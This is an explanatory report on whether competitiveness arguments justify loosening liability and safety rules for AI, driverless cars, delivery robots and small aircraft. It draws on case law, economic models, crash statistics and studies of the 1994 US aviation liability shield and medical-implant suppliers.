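# How industrial competitiveness arguments change national liability and safety rules for AI and other new technologies

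## What do liability and safety rules do, and what is the competitiveness argument against them?

Governments use two kinds of law to limit harm from products. Safety rules apply before harm occurs and may require a firm to pass a test, obtain an approval, build to a design standard or report faults to a regulator. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, applies afterwards. Governments in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have loosened one or both for self-driving vehicles, drones, biotechnology or artificial intelligence (AI). They often give the competitiveness argument, which is that domestic rules cause a country's firms to fall behind foreign rivals or move abroad. A relaxation is any change that reduces what a firm must do before or after selling a product, including delaying a rule or withdrawing a proposed one.

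### Who pays when a robot injures a pedestrian

Trudy Perez is suing Starship Technologies, which runs small food-delivery robots, over an accident in autumn 2023, when she was a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to her lawsuit, a robot crossed in front of her, and when she walked behind it, it reversed and knocked her down (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She says the fall fractured her spine.

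Perez alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely, so her claim falls under fault-based liability. To win, she must prove that the company was careless, for instance by showing that a careful operator would have fitted a rear sensor. An Arizona safety rule, *28-1224. Operation requirements*, requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians, and breaking it would help to prove carelessness. If Starship took every reasonable precaution, however, Perez bears the loss herself.

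Under strict liability, a person injured by a robot would only have to show that the robot caused her injury, and the company would have to pay however careful it had been. *Liability for Accidents*, by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), describes fault-based liability as the dominant rule and strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

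Product liability makes a producer pay for harm that a defective product causes. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if the producer withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A robot that backs into someone might well meet the last test. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and protects bystanders as well as buyers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

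Often more than one firm might owe compensation for an accident. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a bus collision that injured nine people. The EU directive partly addresses this problem by letting victims claim from the importer when the manufacturer is outside the Union.

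A liability shield removes or caps what the firm owes. Under a complete shield, Perez would receive only what Starship chose to give her, and she, her insurer or the public would cover the rest of her losses. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reports that a Starship employee told the police he wanted to send her insurance information and "promo codes". EU member states cannot enact a shield against claims under the directive, because it forbids national laws that limit or exclude them.

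### What the rules do to a firm's choices

Liability also changes what firms do before any accident. In an invented example, a rear sensor costs $50 per robot per year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 injury from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. The sensor reduces expected harm from $200 to $50 per robot per year, which is more than it costs, so society is better off with it. The firm looks only at its own costs, so these savings give it a reason to fit the sensor only if it has to pay for the injuries.

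| Rule | Firm's yearly cost without sensor | Firm's yearly cost with sensor | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 | $100 | Fit it |
| Fault-based liability, where courts treat a missing sensor as careless | $200 | $50 | Fit it |
| Strict liability with a $20,000 cap | $40 | $60 | Leave it off |
| Complete liability shield | $0 | $50 | Leave it off |

Strict and fault-based liability both lead the firm to fit the sensor, but they differ in how many robots it will run. Take a robot that earns $70 a year before sensor and accident costs. Under fault-based liability the firm makes $20 on the robot and runs it, although it costs society $100. Under strict liability the firm would lose $30, so it doesn't run the robot. Shavell proves that, in general, fault-based liability can produce the right level of care and still leave too much of the risky activity.

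A firm with $20,000 in assets faces the same maximum loss as a firm whose liability is capped at $20,000, because it cannot pay more than it has. Arizona's statute *28-1228. Insurance* addresses this by requiring any business that operates delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

A regulator could instead order firms to fit the sensor. That works even where nobody would sue, but the regulator has to know that the sensor is worth its price. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four considerations: whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because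 regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape paying.

AI strengthens the case for having both liability and safety rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that fault-based liability should be the main form of liability for developers of advanced AI models, but that it is inadequate alone. A developer that investigates and discloses a danger may give future claimants evidence against it, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research that everyone else relies on. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

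There is also a reasonable case for limiting liability. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that because courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from entering a market or trying something new, even when the activity would benefit society. It proposes setting safety standards in advance and letting compliance reduce a firm's liability, or in some situations remove it. Unlike an unconditional exemption, this protection depends on meeting a safety rule.

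### The forms that relaxation takes

Arizona's law on delivery robots limits regulation in two common ways. *28-1222. Applicability of laws to personal delivery devices* provides that a robot operating within the rules "is not a vehicle", so the state's vehicle rules do not apply to it. *28-1227. Local authority regulations; peace officers* forbids cities to regulate the robots inconsistently with state law, though cities may still ban them from particular zones or at particular hours for safety reasons. Before September 2020 the state speed limit was 7 miles per hour unless a city allowed more, according to the Arizona State Senate's summary, *personal delivery devices*. Under *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits*, the limit in pedestrian areas is now 12, and a city that thinks this unsafe may go no lower than 7.

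| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Exemption | Arizona does not count a compliant delivery robot as a vehicle. |
| Lighter reporting | In 2025 US regulators narrowed the range of automated-driving crashes that firms must report. |
| Delay | The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. |
| Withdrawal of a proposal | The European Commission dropped its draft directive on AI liability. |
| Conditional approval | Japan lets firms sell some cell therapies for a limited time while they gather evidence that the therapies work. |
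| Regulatory sandbox | A city suspends some traffic rules for one firm's robots, on set streets, for a supervised one-year trial. |
| Liability shield | Since 1994 a US law has barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. |
| Pre-emption of stricter local law | An Arizona city may not hold delivery robots to 5 miles per hour. |

A government that drops a safety requirement also weakens liability, because a victim can no longer cite a breach of that requirement as evidence of a defect or carelessness. Some reforms relax certain rules while adding others. Arizona's 2020 reform, for example, also introduced rules on insurance. Governments can also attach conditions to a relaxation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes proposals to grant AI firms immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. Whether such an exchange lowers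 protection overall depends on how demanding the audits are.

### The argument in four premises

The competitiveness argument needs four things to be true.

1. Foreign rivals are ahead of domestic firms, or are catching up with them.
2. The rule is a real cause of the lag, or of the shrinking lead.
3. Loosening the rule would close the gap, or preserve the lead.
4. The protection that people lose is small, or worth giving up.

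The claim that rivals are ahead is the easiest to check, once people agree on a measure such as driverless vehicles in service, therapies on sale or share of world exports. The choice of measure matters because a country can trail in sales and lead in research. The claim that rivals are catching up is vaguer, and people in a leading country can make it at almost any time. A gap that narrows over several years would be evidence for it, but one impressive foreign launch is weak support.

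It is harder to establish that these rules cause domestic firms to fall behind. Safety rules and product liability usually depend on where a product is sold, regardless of its maker's nationality, as in the EU's treatment of importers. Foreign and domestic firms therefore carry much the same burden in that market, so it is not obvious why the rules would favour foreign firms. Supporters of the argument have two reasonable answers. Firms learn most in their home market, so a slow start there leaves them with less experience than rivals gain elsewhere. Small domestic firms may also find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear than large foreign firms do. The claim would be stronger if domestic firms launched the same product first in countries with looser rules, or if fewer firms entered the market after the rule took effect while entry did not fall in similar countries. It would be weaker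 if the lag began before the rule, if the leading rivals worked under equally strict rules, or if domestic firms lagged just as badly in products the rule does not cover. Shortages of capital or engineers would better explain a lag that extends to those products.

A vague, mild rule could also hold firms back more than a clear, strict one. EU legislators wrote in the preamble to their directive that revising strict product liability for the digital age would encourage the uptake of AI, partly by giving businesses more legal certainty. They cited no evidence there, but the idea fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, in which unpredictability is what deters firms.

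Even if a rule did cause domestic firms to fall behind, that may not be a good reason to repeal it. By the time the government acts, rivals may have factories and customers that a late starter cannot quickly match. They may also loosen their own rules in response, leaving relative positions unchanged. Looser rules would also apply to foreign firms that sell in the country, and those firms may be the quickest to take advantage of them. Domestic investment or sales that rose after the change, and rose faster than in places that kept their rules, would suggest that it had helped. Unchanged launch dates would suggest that it had not.

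The last premise combines a factual question with a judgement. The factual question is how much extra harm follows, which requires comparing injuries with how much people use the product. The premise is stronger if the harm rate stays steady or if other protections survive, such as strict liability that still applies after a government drops an approval step. It is weaker if the harm rate rises, or if a government relaxes safety rules and liability together, leaving little to restrain firms or pay victims. Governments that lighten reporting duties lose some of the data needed to test the premise. Whether the gain justifies the harm is a judgement, and partly one about fairness. The harm can fall on people who weren't using the product, such as Perez, who had not ordered any food.

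### Other reasons for loosening a rule

Officials seldom rely on the competitiveness argument alone. One way to separate their reasons is to ask which would still apply if there were no foreign rivals.

Some arguments against liability and safety rules do not depend on competition with other countries. One is that a new product is safer than what it replaces. *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs’ Personal Delivery Device*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, argues that delivery robots are far less likely than cars to injure anyone seriously. Accident data can test that claim, whether or not another country is ahead. Another argument is that a rule is badly drafted. A rule that requires a brake pedal in a driverless vehicle needs rewriting, which a government can do without lowering protection. If technical standards are not ready, firms cannot show that they comply, which justifies a delay only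 until the standards exist. A shortage of workers is a reason to want more robots from any maker, including foreign ones, whereas someone worried about competitiveness would count a surge in imported robots as a defeat.

Innovation is the reason for limiting liability most easily confused with competitiveness. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so as not to hamper innovation or research. The exemption applies equally to programmers in Brazil and Belgium, so it gives European firms no particular advantage over their rivals.

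### When the same argument tightens rules

Fear of foreign rivals can also make rules stricter. A government that believes its firms are behind can leave their duties unchanged and make foreign products harder to sell, through a ban or a rule about where parts come from. The United States has restricted Chinese car software and foreign-made drones, citing national security. Such measures do not depend on whether domestic safety rules caused the lag. They mainly hurt buyers, who lose cheaper or better products, some of which may be safer than the domestic ones. A government can also loosen a rule for everyone while shutting foreign firms out, so that its own industry gets most of the benefit.

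## How could one tell whether a relaxed rule caused harm?

The competitiveness argument assumes that people lose little protection when a government loosens a rule. Testing this assumption requires four quantities. Total harm is the number of deaths, injuries or other losses that a product causes in a given period. Exposure is how much people use the product, such as miles driven, flights flown or patients treated. The harm rate is total harm divided by exposure. Displaced harm is the harm that whatever the product replaced would have caused, such as crashes that human drivers would have had on trips now made by driverless cars.

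Most relaxations are meant to increase use of a technology, so total accidents can rise even as the rate of harm, such as accidents per mile driven, falls. A rise in accidents therefore doesn't by itself show that the technology has become more dangerous.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a government drops an approval step for driverless cars. Automated driving then grows from 10 million to 100 million miles a year while its serious-crash rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 per million miles, so serious crashes rise from 5 to 30 a year. A critic could truthfully cite the sixfold rise in crashes, and the industry the 40% fall in the crash rate.

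Neither figure shows whether the roads as a whole are safer. If human drivers have 0.6 serious crashes per million miles, the answer depends on how many of the 90 million new automated miles people would otherwise have driven themselves.

| Share of new miles that replace human driving | Human crashes avoided | Extra automated crashes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 25 | 29 fewer |
| Half | 27 | 25 | 2 fewer |
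| A third | 18 | 25 | 7 more |

The break-even point is about 42 million replaced miles, or 46% of the new ones. Real services could be above or below such a threshold, because robotaxis also drive empty. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports a study which found that California's robotaxis, like human ride-hailing cars, travel almost half their miles without a passenger. If every passenger would otherwise have driven the same route in a private car, only slightly more than half of a robotaxi's miles would replace human ones. The share would be higher if passengers would have hailed a human driver, whose empty miles would also be replaced, and lower if they would have taken a train.

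It is hard to find out what passengers would have done without robotaxis. The data firm YipitData compared the Uber, Lyft and Waymo rides of Uber customers who began using Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, with those of customers who never did. The 268 people who took up Waymo were already taking 72% more Uber trips than the others, so the groups differed from the start. Ride receipts also leave out trips in people's own cars.

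The example has so far compared dates before and after the relaxation, but automated driving might have grown without it. Suppose that under the old rule it would have reached 40 million miles, with only 0.25 crashes per million because the approval step caught some faults. The harm rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3 after the relaxation, but it would have fallen further under the old rule. There would have been 10 automated crashes, plus 36 human ones if people had driven the other 60 million miles themselves, for a total of 46, compared with 30 under the relaxed rule. The relaxation therefore made driverless cars more dangerous but still prevented 16 crashes overall. If people would have driven only half of those 60 million miles, the relaxation led to 2 more crashes than the old rule would have.

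The effect of a relaxed rule can also change over time. In the *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the outcome depends on how fast the vehicles spread, how they change demand for travel, and how their safety develops. A government might reasonably accept a small early risk if firms learn from the extra miles. To judge whether the risk was justified, it would have to track the harm rate for years after the change.

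### Why rare harms take so long to measure

Deaths are rare enough that a dangerous product can go a long time without causing one. Let F be the chance of a death per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a fleet must drive so far without a death that a rate of F would have produced at least one with probability C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C gives:

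n = −ln(1 − C) / F

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, roughly 3 divided by that rate, to show with 95% confidence that their own rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

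By the same formula, if a fleet has driven 20 million miles without a death, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles. That limit is about fourteen times the rate for human drivers.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show a 20% improvement at a 95% confidence level, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real.

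| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that the rate fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. Firms also change their cars' software, so data from early miles may not apply to the current version.

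Counting minor crashes gives an answer sooner, but it may not show whether a relaxed rule led to more severe crashes. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from driverless-car firms, insurers and universities, warns that minor crashes often have different causes from severe ones. For example, a car that rarely scrapes a bumper may still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

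Small numbers also weaken the worked example, in which the crash rate appears to fall from five in 10 million miles to 30 in 100 million. If the true rate had never changed, chance alone would still put at least five of the 35 crashes in the 10 million miles about one time in five.

### Designs that stand in for the counterfactual

Researchers can't observe what would have happened if the rule had stayed in place, so they look for a comparison. In another invented example, state A raises its speed limit for delivery robots and state B does not. Over the following year, injuries per million deliveries rise from 4 to 5 in A and from 3 to 3.5 in B. Three common study designs give different estimates of how much A's change affected injuries.

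| Design | Calculation | Estimated effect of the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 5 − 4 | +1 |
| Comparison of jurisdictions | 5 − 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference-in-differences | (5 − 4) − (3.5 − 3) | +0.5 |

The before-and-after design attributes to the speed limit the effects of everything else that changed that year, such as an icy winter or busier pavements. Comparing jurisdictions attributes every lasting difference between the states to the speed limit, although A's rate was already higher before the change. Difference-in-differences removes the effects of lasting differences between the two states and of shocks that hit them equally. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its kind.

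The weak point of this comparison is the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that the gap between A and B would have stayed the same without the new limit. If the gap had already been widening by 0.3 a year, most of the estimated effect would have happened anyway. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting the earlier trend forward, which would reduce the estimated effect to 0.2. This improves the estimate only if the earlier trend would have continued.

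Researchers can partly test the assumption of parallel trends when states change their rules at different dates. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), they cannot test it when the change happens everywhere at once. One alternative is synthetic control, which combines several unchanged places into a weighted average that closely tracks the record of the state that relaxed its rule, up to the date of the change. A national relaxation leaves no unchanged state to use, and foreign countries differ from one another in many more ways than neighbouring states do.

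Some laws apply only above or below a certain age or size, so researchers can compare products on either side of the cut-off. For example, a US law bars most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Aircraft just under that age should be much like those just over it, apart from their legal position. The comparison is less convincing if firms can choose their side of the cut-off, for instance by trimming a drone's weight to escape a rule. There may also be few accidents involving products close to the cut-off, and the result may not hold for products far from it.

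### What spoils the comparison

A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires firms to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Firms no longer have to report a crash if another vehicle hits the driverless car, the likely damage is $1,000 or less, and nothing more serious happens. The number of reported crashes would have fallen even if every car had driven exactly as before.

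Differences in reporting also distort comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police hear of fewer than half of human crashes that cause injury or damage, so comparing police records with near-complete company reports makes driverless cars look worse than they are. One remedy is to compare only crashes that set off an airbag, which are less likely to go unreported.

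Firms also choose where to operate. If the riskiest ones move to the most lenient state, its harm rate will rise even if the rule made no firm less careful. Residents of that state suffer real extra harm, but some of it has moved from elsewhere. Cautious firms can bias the comparison in the other direction by starting on safer streets. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes one service in San Francisco that first operated in areas where the ordinary crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch it moved into busier areas, and the ordinary crash rate for its mix of streets was then more than 30% above that average. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the difference between the streets to the launch, or to any rule that allowed it.

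Comparing states can miss the harm from a relaxed rule when companies sell the same product everywhere. A robot maker that designs one model for all fifty states may build it to satisfy the strictest, which gives people in lenient states protection that their own law does not require. If the strictest state then relaxes its rule, the maker may remove a sensor from every robot it sells. Injuries would rise equally in all the states, so a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in the state that relaxed its rule with the change in the others, would estimate an effect of zero.

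Some harms appear long after a study ends. A cell therapy might cause cancer ten years after treatment, and a two-year follow-up would miss it however many patients took part. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring exposure in years since treatment, but they still have to wait. Firms can also act before a rule change takes effect. For example, they might delay a launch until the lighter rule begins, which leaves unusually few launches in the "before" period.

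### "No evidence of harm"

Finding no evidence of harm means more if someone would probably have noticed the harm had it existed. Suppose, in another invented example, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a relaxed rule caused harm. If the reporting system would catch such harm nine times in ten, a lack of reports should lower the official's estimate to about 9%. If it would catch the harm only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

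Nobody can calculate a harm rate for American driverless cars from NHTSA's records alone, because the agency collects crash reports but does not require firms to report their mileage or the number of vehicles they run. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only their own company had published mileage and crash data suited to such research. Those data make Waymo's safety easier to check, but they are weak evidence about firms that publish nothing, and a firm with a poor record has less reason to publish it. NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It described the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and said that mileage would add to firms' burden. Officials can still request mileage when they investigate a particular firm.

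There was even less information about AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU required developers of advanced AI to report incidents. Brazil had proposed such a requirement, while Canada, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States had none. The paper also cites legal guidance that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, so the threat of lawsuits can reduce both evidence of harm and research into it.

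Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence can justify delaying limits on what firms may build, but is itself a reason to make them document and report what they do. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. But reports are one of the main ways to learn about those risks, so his argument is stronger against burdensome restrictions than against record-keeping, which can be a modest burden. NHTSA estimates that its crash-reporting order takes about 110 firms 19,208 hours a year, or roughly 175 hours each.

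## What happened when the United States shielded industries from lawsuits?

Congress has shielded several American industries from lawsuits, and some of these laws create natural comparison groups. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects the maker of a small aircraft only after the aircraft is 18 years old, so researchers can compare planes above and below that age. Economists have also compared medical implants with other medical devices before and after a sudden rise in lawsuits.

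### Why Congress shielded aircraft makers

General aviation is civil flying outside scheduled airlines, mostly in small propeller planes. American sales collapsed after the late 1970s while manufacturers' liability costs rose (Rodriguez, 2005, *Tort Reform & GARA*).

| | 1978 | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sold in the year | about 18,000 | 928 (1994) |
| Piston-engine planes among them | about 14,000 | 555 (1994) |
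| Makers' product liability costs | $24 million | over $200 million (1992) |
| Industry's trade balance | $340 million surplus | $800 million deficit (1992) |

Planes stay in service for decades, and a maker could be sued over any plane it had ever built. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, yet for the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, including at least one over a 47-year-old plane. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Beech studied 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, but it still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

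Aircraft makers lobbied for a time limit on lawsuits. Cessna's chairman called unlimited exposure to lawsuits "the sole reason" that its single-engine lines had closed and stayed closed. Pilots' associations believed that lawsuits made planes expensive and held back better equipment, so they joined the lobbying even though their members would lose the right to sue. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill, but it passed the Senate 91 to 8.

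Competitiveness was one reason among several, along with lost jobs and the price of planes. A chapter in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called the high cost of product liability a major reason production had almost stopped, and noted that at least 30% of American-made small aircraft had once been exported. The claim that the law hurt domestic firms more than foreign ones was stronger here than usual, because much of the cost came from planes sold decades earlier, and a foreign maker with few old planes in America would have avoided it. The timing fits the argument less well, since the trade surplus had already become a $200 million deficit by 1981, five years before Cessna closed its lines.

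The Act bars suits against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, outside scheduled passenger service, once 18 years have passed since the first delivery. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Four groups can still sue:

- people whose claim rests on information that the maker hid from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety;
- passengers travelling for emergency medical treatment;
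- people who were not on board, such as someone on the ground;
- owners with a written warranty longer than 18 years.

After a 22-year-old Bell helicopter crashed in 1998 and killed four people, a California appeals court let the case go ahead under the exception for hidden information, because Bell had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part.

### How much of the recovery came from the Act

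Four months after the Act became law, Cessna decided to build a new factory for single-engine aircraft, which opened in 1996. Piper left bankruptcy in 1995. The manufacturers' association counted 25,000 more jobs in the industry within five years, and by 2001 sales had reached about 3,000 aircraft a year, according to Rodriguez. That was more than three times the 1994 figure but only a sixth of the 1978 figure.

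The Act probably deserves credit for Cessna's return, since the company had named liability as its only obstacle and acted within months. The effect on the wider industry is harder to judge, because there was no comparable industry without the Act and the American economy grew strongly for the rest of the decade. Opponents blamed the earlier slump on two recessions, a shrinking number of pilots, a luxury tax and a glut of planes built in the 1970s. Tarry and Truitt, two political scientists, also blamed interest rates, though they accepted that the industry had faced too many frivolous and expensive suits.

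Liability costs reduced sales, but falling sales also raised the liability cost per plane. If makers had still been selling 18,000 planes a year, $200 million in liability costs would have added about $11,000 to each. Spread over the 928 planes they sold in 1994, it comes to more than $215,000 each. A fall in sales for some other reason would therefore have made liability costs look ruinous, and the higher prices would then have reduced sales further.

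Liability also delayed some improvements. Unison Industries, which made ignition systems, had been working on an electronic replacement before 1985 but held it back. One of its executives told Congress that the company feared a better product would make its existing ones look unsafe in court. Unison invested $3.4 million in the new system after the Act passed, which the executive testified it would not otherwise have done. The testimony comes from a company that benefited from the Act, but the motive is plausible, and a similar one appears in later research on medical devices.

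Some of the liability moved to other firms. Insurance premiums stabilised for aircraft manufacturers but tripled for some maintenance shops and flight schools as lawyers looked for other defendants.

### What happened to accidents

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was safe from lawsuits, despite worries that planes would become more dangerous. Tabarrok's summary on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, puts the decrease at about 13.6%.

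The proposed explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost. Suppose a crash would cost a plane's owner $100,000, of which he could expect to recover $40,000 by suing. An extra inspection costs $80 and cuts the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000. While he can sue, the inspection saves him only $60 on average, so he skips it. Once the plane turns 18 and he can no longer sue, it saves him $100 on average, so he pays for it.

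A liability shield normally changes the behaviour of makers and users at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. They can be separated under the aircraft Act because a maker cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. Any sudden change at that age must come from owners and pilots, or from a regulator or repair shop that treats the plane differently.

In the 2008 working version of their paper, Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they drew half the sample from planes that had crashed, then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They adjusted for each plane's age, model, year of construction and use.

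| Comparison | Change in a plane's yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger planes, before and after 1994 | 11.2% lower |
| Planes that passed 18 after 1994, against their expected trend with age | 11.6% lower |
| Planes aged 19 against planes aged 17, before and after 1994 | about 15% lower, not statistically significant |
| Planes over 18, before and after an imaginary law of 1987 | no significant change |

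The close agreement between the top two estimates is the best evidence that the Act caused the change. The first depends mainly on what happened in 1994, when about 70% of the fleet lost cover at once, and some other event that year could have affected old planes. The second depends on planes that reached 18 in different years. The imaginary law tests whether planes become safer at 18 for some unrelated reason, and it gives no sign that they do.

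Helland and Tabarrok then looked for changes in behaviour. In surveys, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and the share of hours flown at night, which averaged 13%, fell by about two-thirds. But the surveys covered only two years after the Act, and the fall in total hours was not statistically significant in their preferred estimate.

Precautions were harder to measure. Accident reports list them, but only for planes that crashed, whose pilots may have been unusually careless. Accidents that investigators attributed to weather alone should involve careful and careless pilots in roughly their normal proportions, so the analysis used those. In those accidents, pilots were more likely after the Act to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have had a recent inspection. The share of recommended precautions they took rose by about a tenth.

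The study measures accidents per plane per year, which is closer to total harm than to harm per hour flown. Part of the drop in accidents came from people flying less, which is a loss to them and does not make each remaining hour safer. In the raw data, accidents per flight hour among older planes fell only slightly, if at all.

The effect on deaths is also uncertain, partly because the findings changed between versions of the study. Helland and Tabarrok estimated in 2008 that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year, compared with 689 deaths in 1993, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell in the same proportion as all accidents. When they divided accidents by severity, only minor ones had fallen, and by an implausible amount. A fall limited to minor accidents makes some sense, since pilots already have every reason to avoid a fatal crash. However, Tabarrok's summary of the published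 version reports a clear fall in major accidents that involved no mechanical failure.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping older planes in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%, and that the resulting reliance on older aircraft raised the accident rate by 25–35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also pushed buyers towards home-built planes, which crash more often. The accident estimate attributes nearly all of the lost sales to liability. If interest rates or the 1970s glut of planes caused half of the collapse, liability would be responsible for only about half of the extra accidents.

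### Why the result may not apply to other victims

Pilots can prevent many of the accidents that hurt them, because they know the risks well and choose when to fly and how often to inspect the plane. Trudy Perez, the parking attendant who says a delivery robot reversed into her, had no comparable choices. Taking away her right to sue would do little to make her more careful, since she could hardly have taken more care, and it would give the company less reason to fit a sensor. Proposed liability shields for AI developers raise the same concern, because an AI system may harm people who never chose to use it.

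Congress accepted part of this reasoning. According to Rodriguez, it let people on the ground and emergency patients keep the right to sue because, unlike the pilots, they had not agreed to give it up. Ordinary passengers still lost that right.

The study also cannot show how a shield affects the design of new products, because it holds design fixed. Makers of new planes still face 18 years of possible lawsuits, and the FAA still approves each design and requires yearly inspections. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that their result would hold for products with less regulation and less safety information.

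### When suppliers stopped selling materials for implants

Liability had a much larger effect on innovation in one case where it fell on a firm that had little to do with the product. In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the joints.

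*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what followed. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so the company would have had to supply material for 800 million joints to earn that much in revenue. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

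A simple model in the 2019 version of the paper shows why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material varies evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit costs the supplier nothing to produce but brings an expected legal cost of *l*. The most profitable price is:

p = (1 + l) / 2

The share of implant makers who buy is then (1 − *l*) / 2, so half buy when there is no legal risk and 30% buy when *l* is 0.4. Once *l* reaches 1, no price that a buyer would accept covers the legal cost, and the supplier leaves the implant market. If the supplier's other markets are much larger, its incentive to develop new polymers hardly changes.

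Galasso and Luo studied 46,645 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. Their difference-in-differences study compared implants with other devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears and suits against the makers might explain a decline. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap then widened each year as more suppliers left. Patents by American implant firms also fell further than those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This supports the explanation that implant patents fell because suppliers left, since foreign and American firms faced similar demand and similar risks of being sued in the American market. Patents on the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

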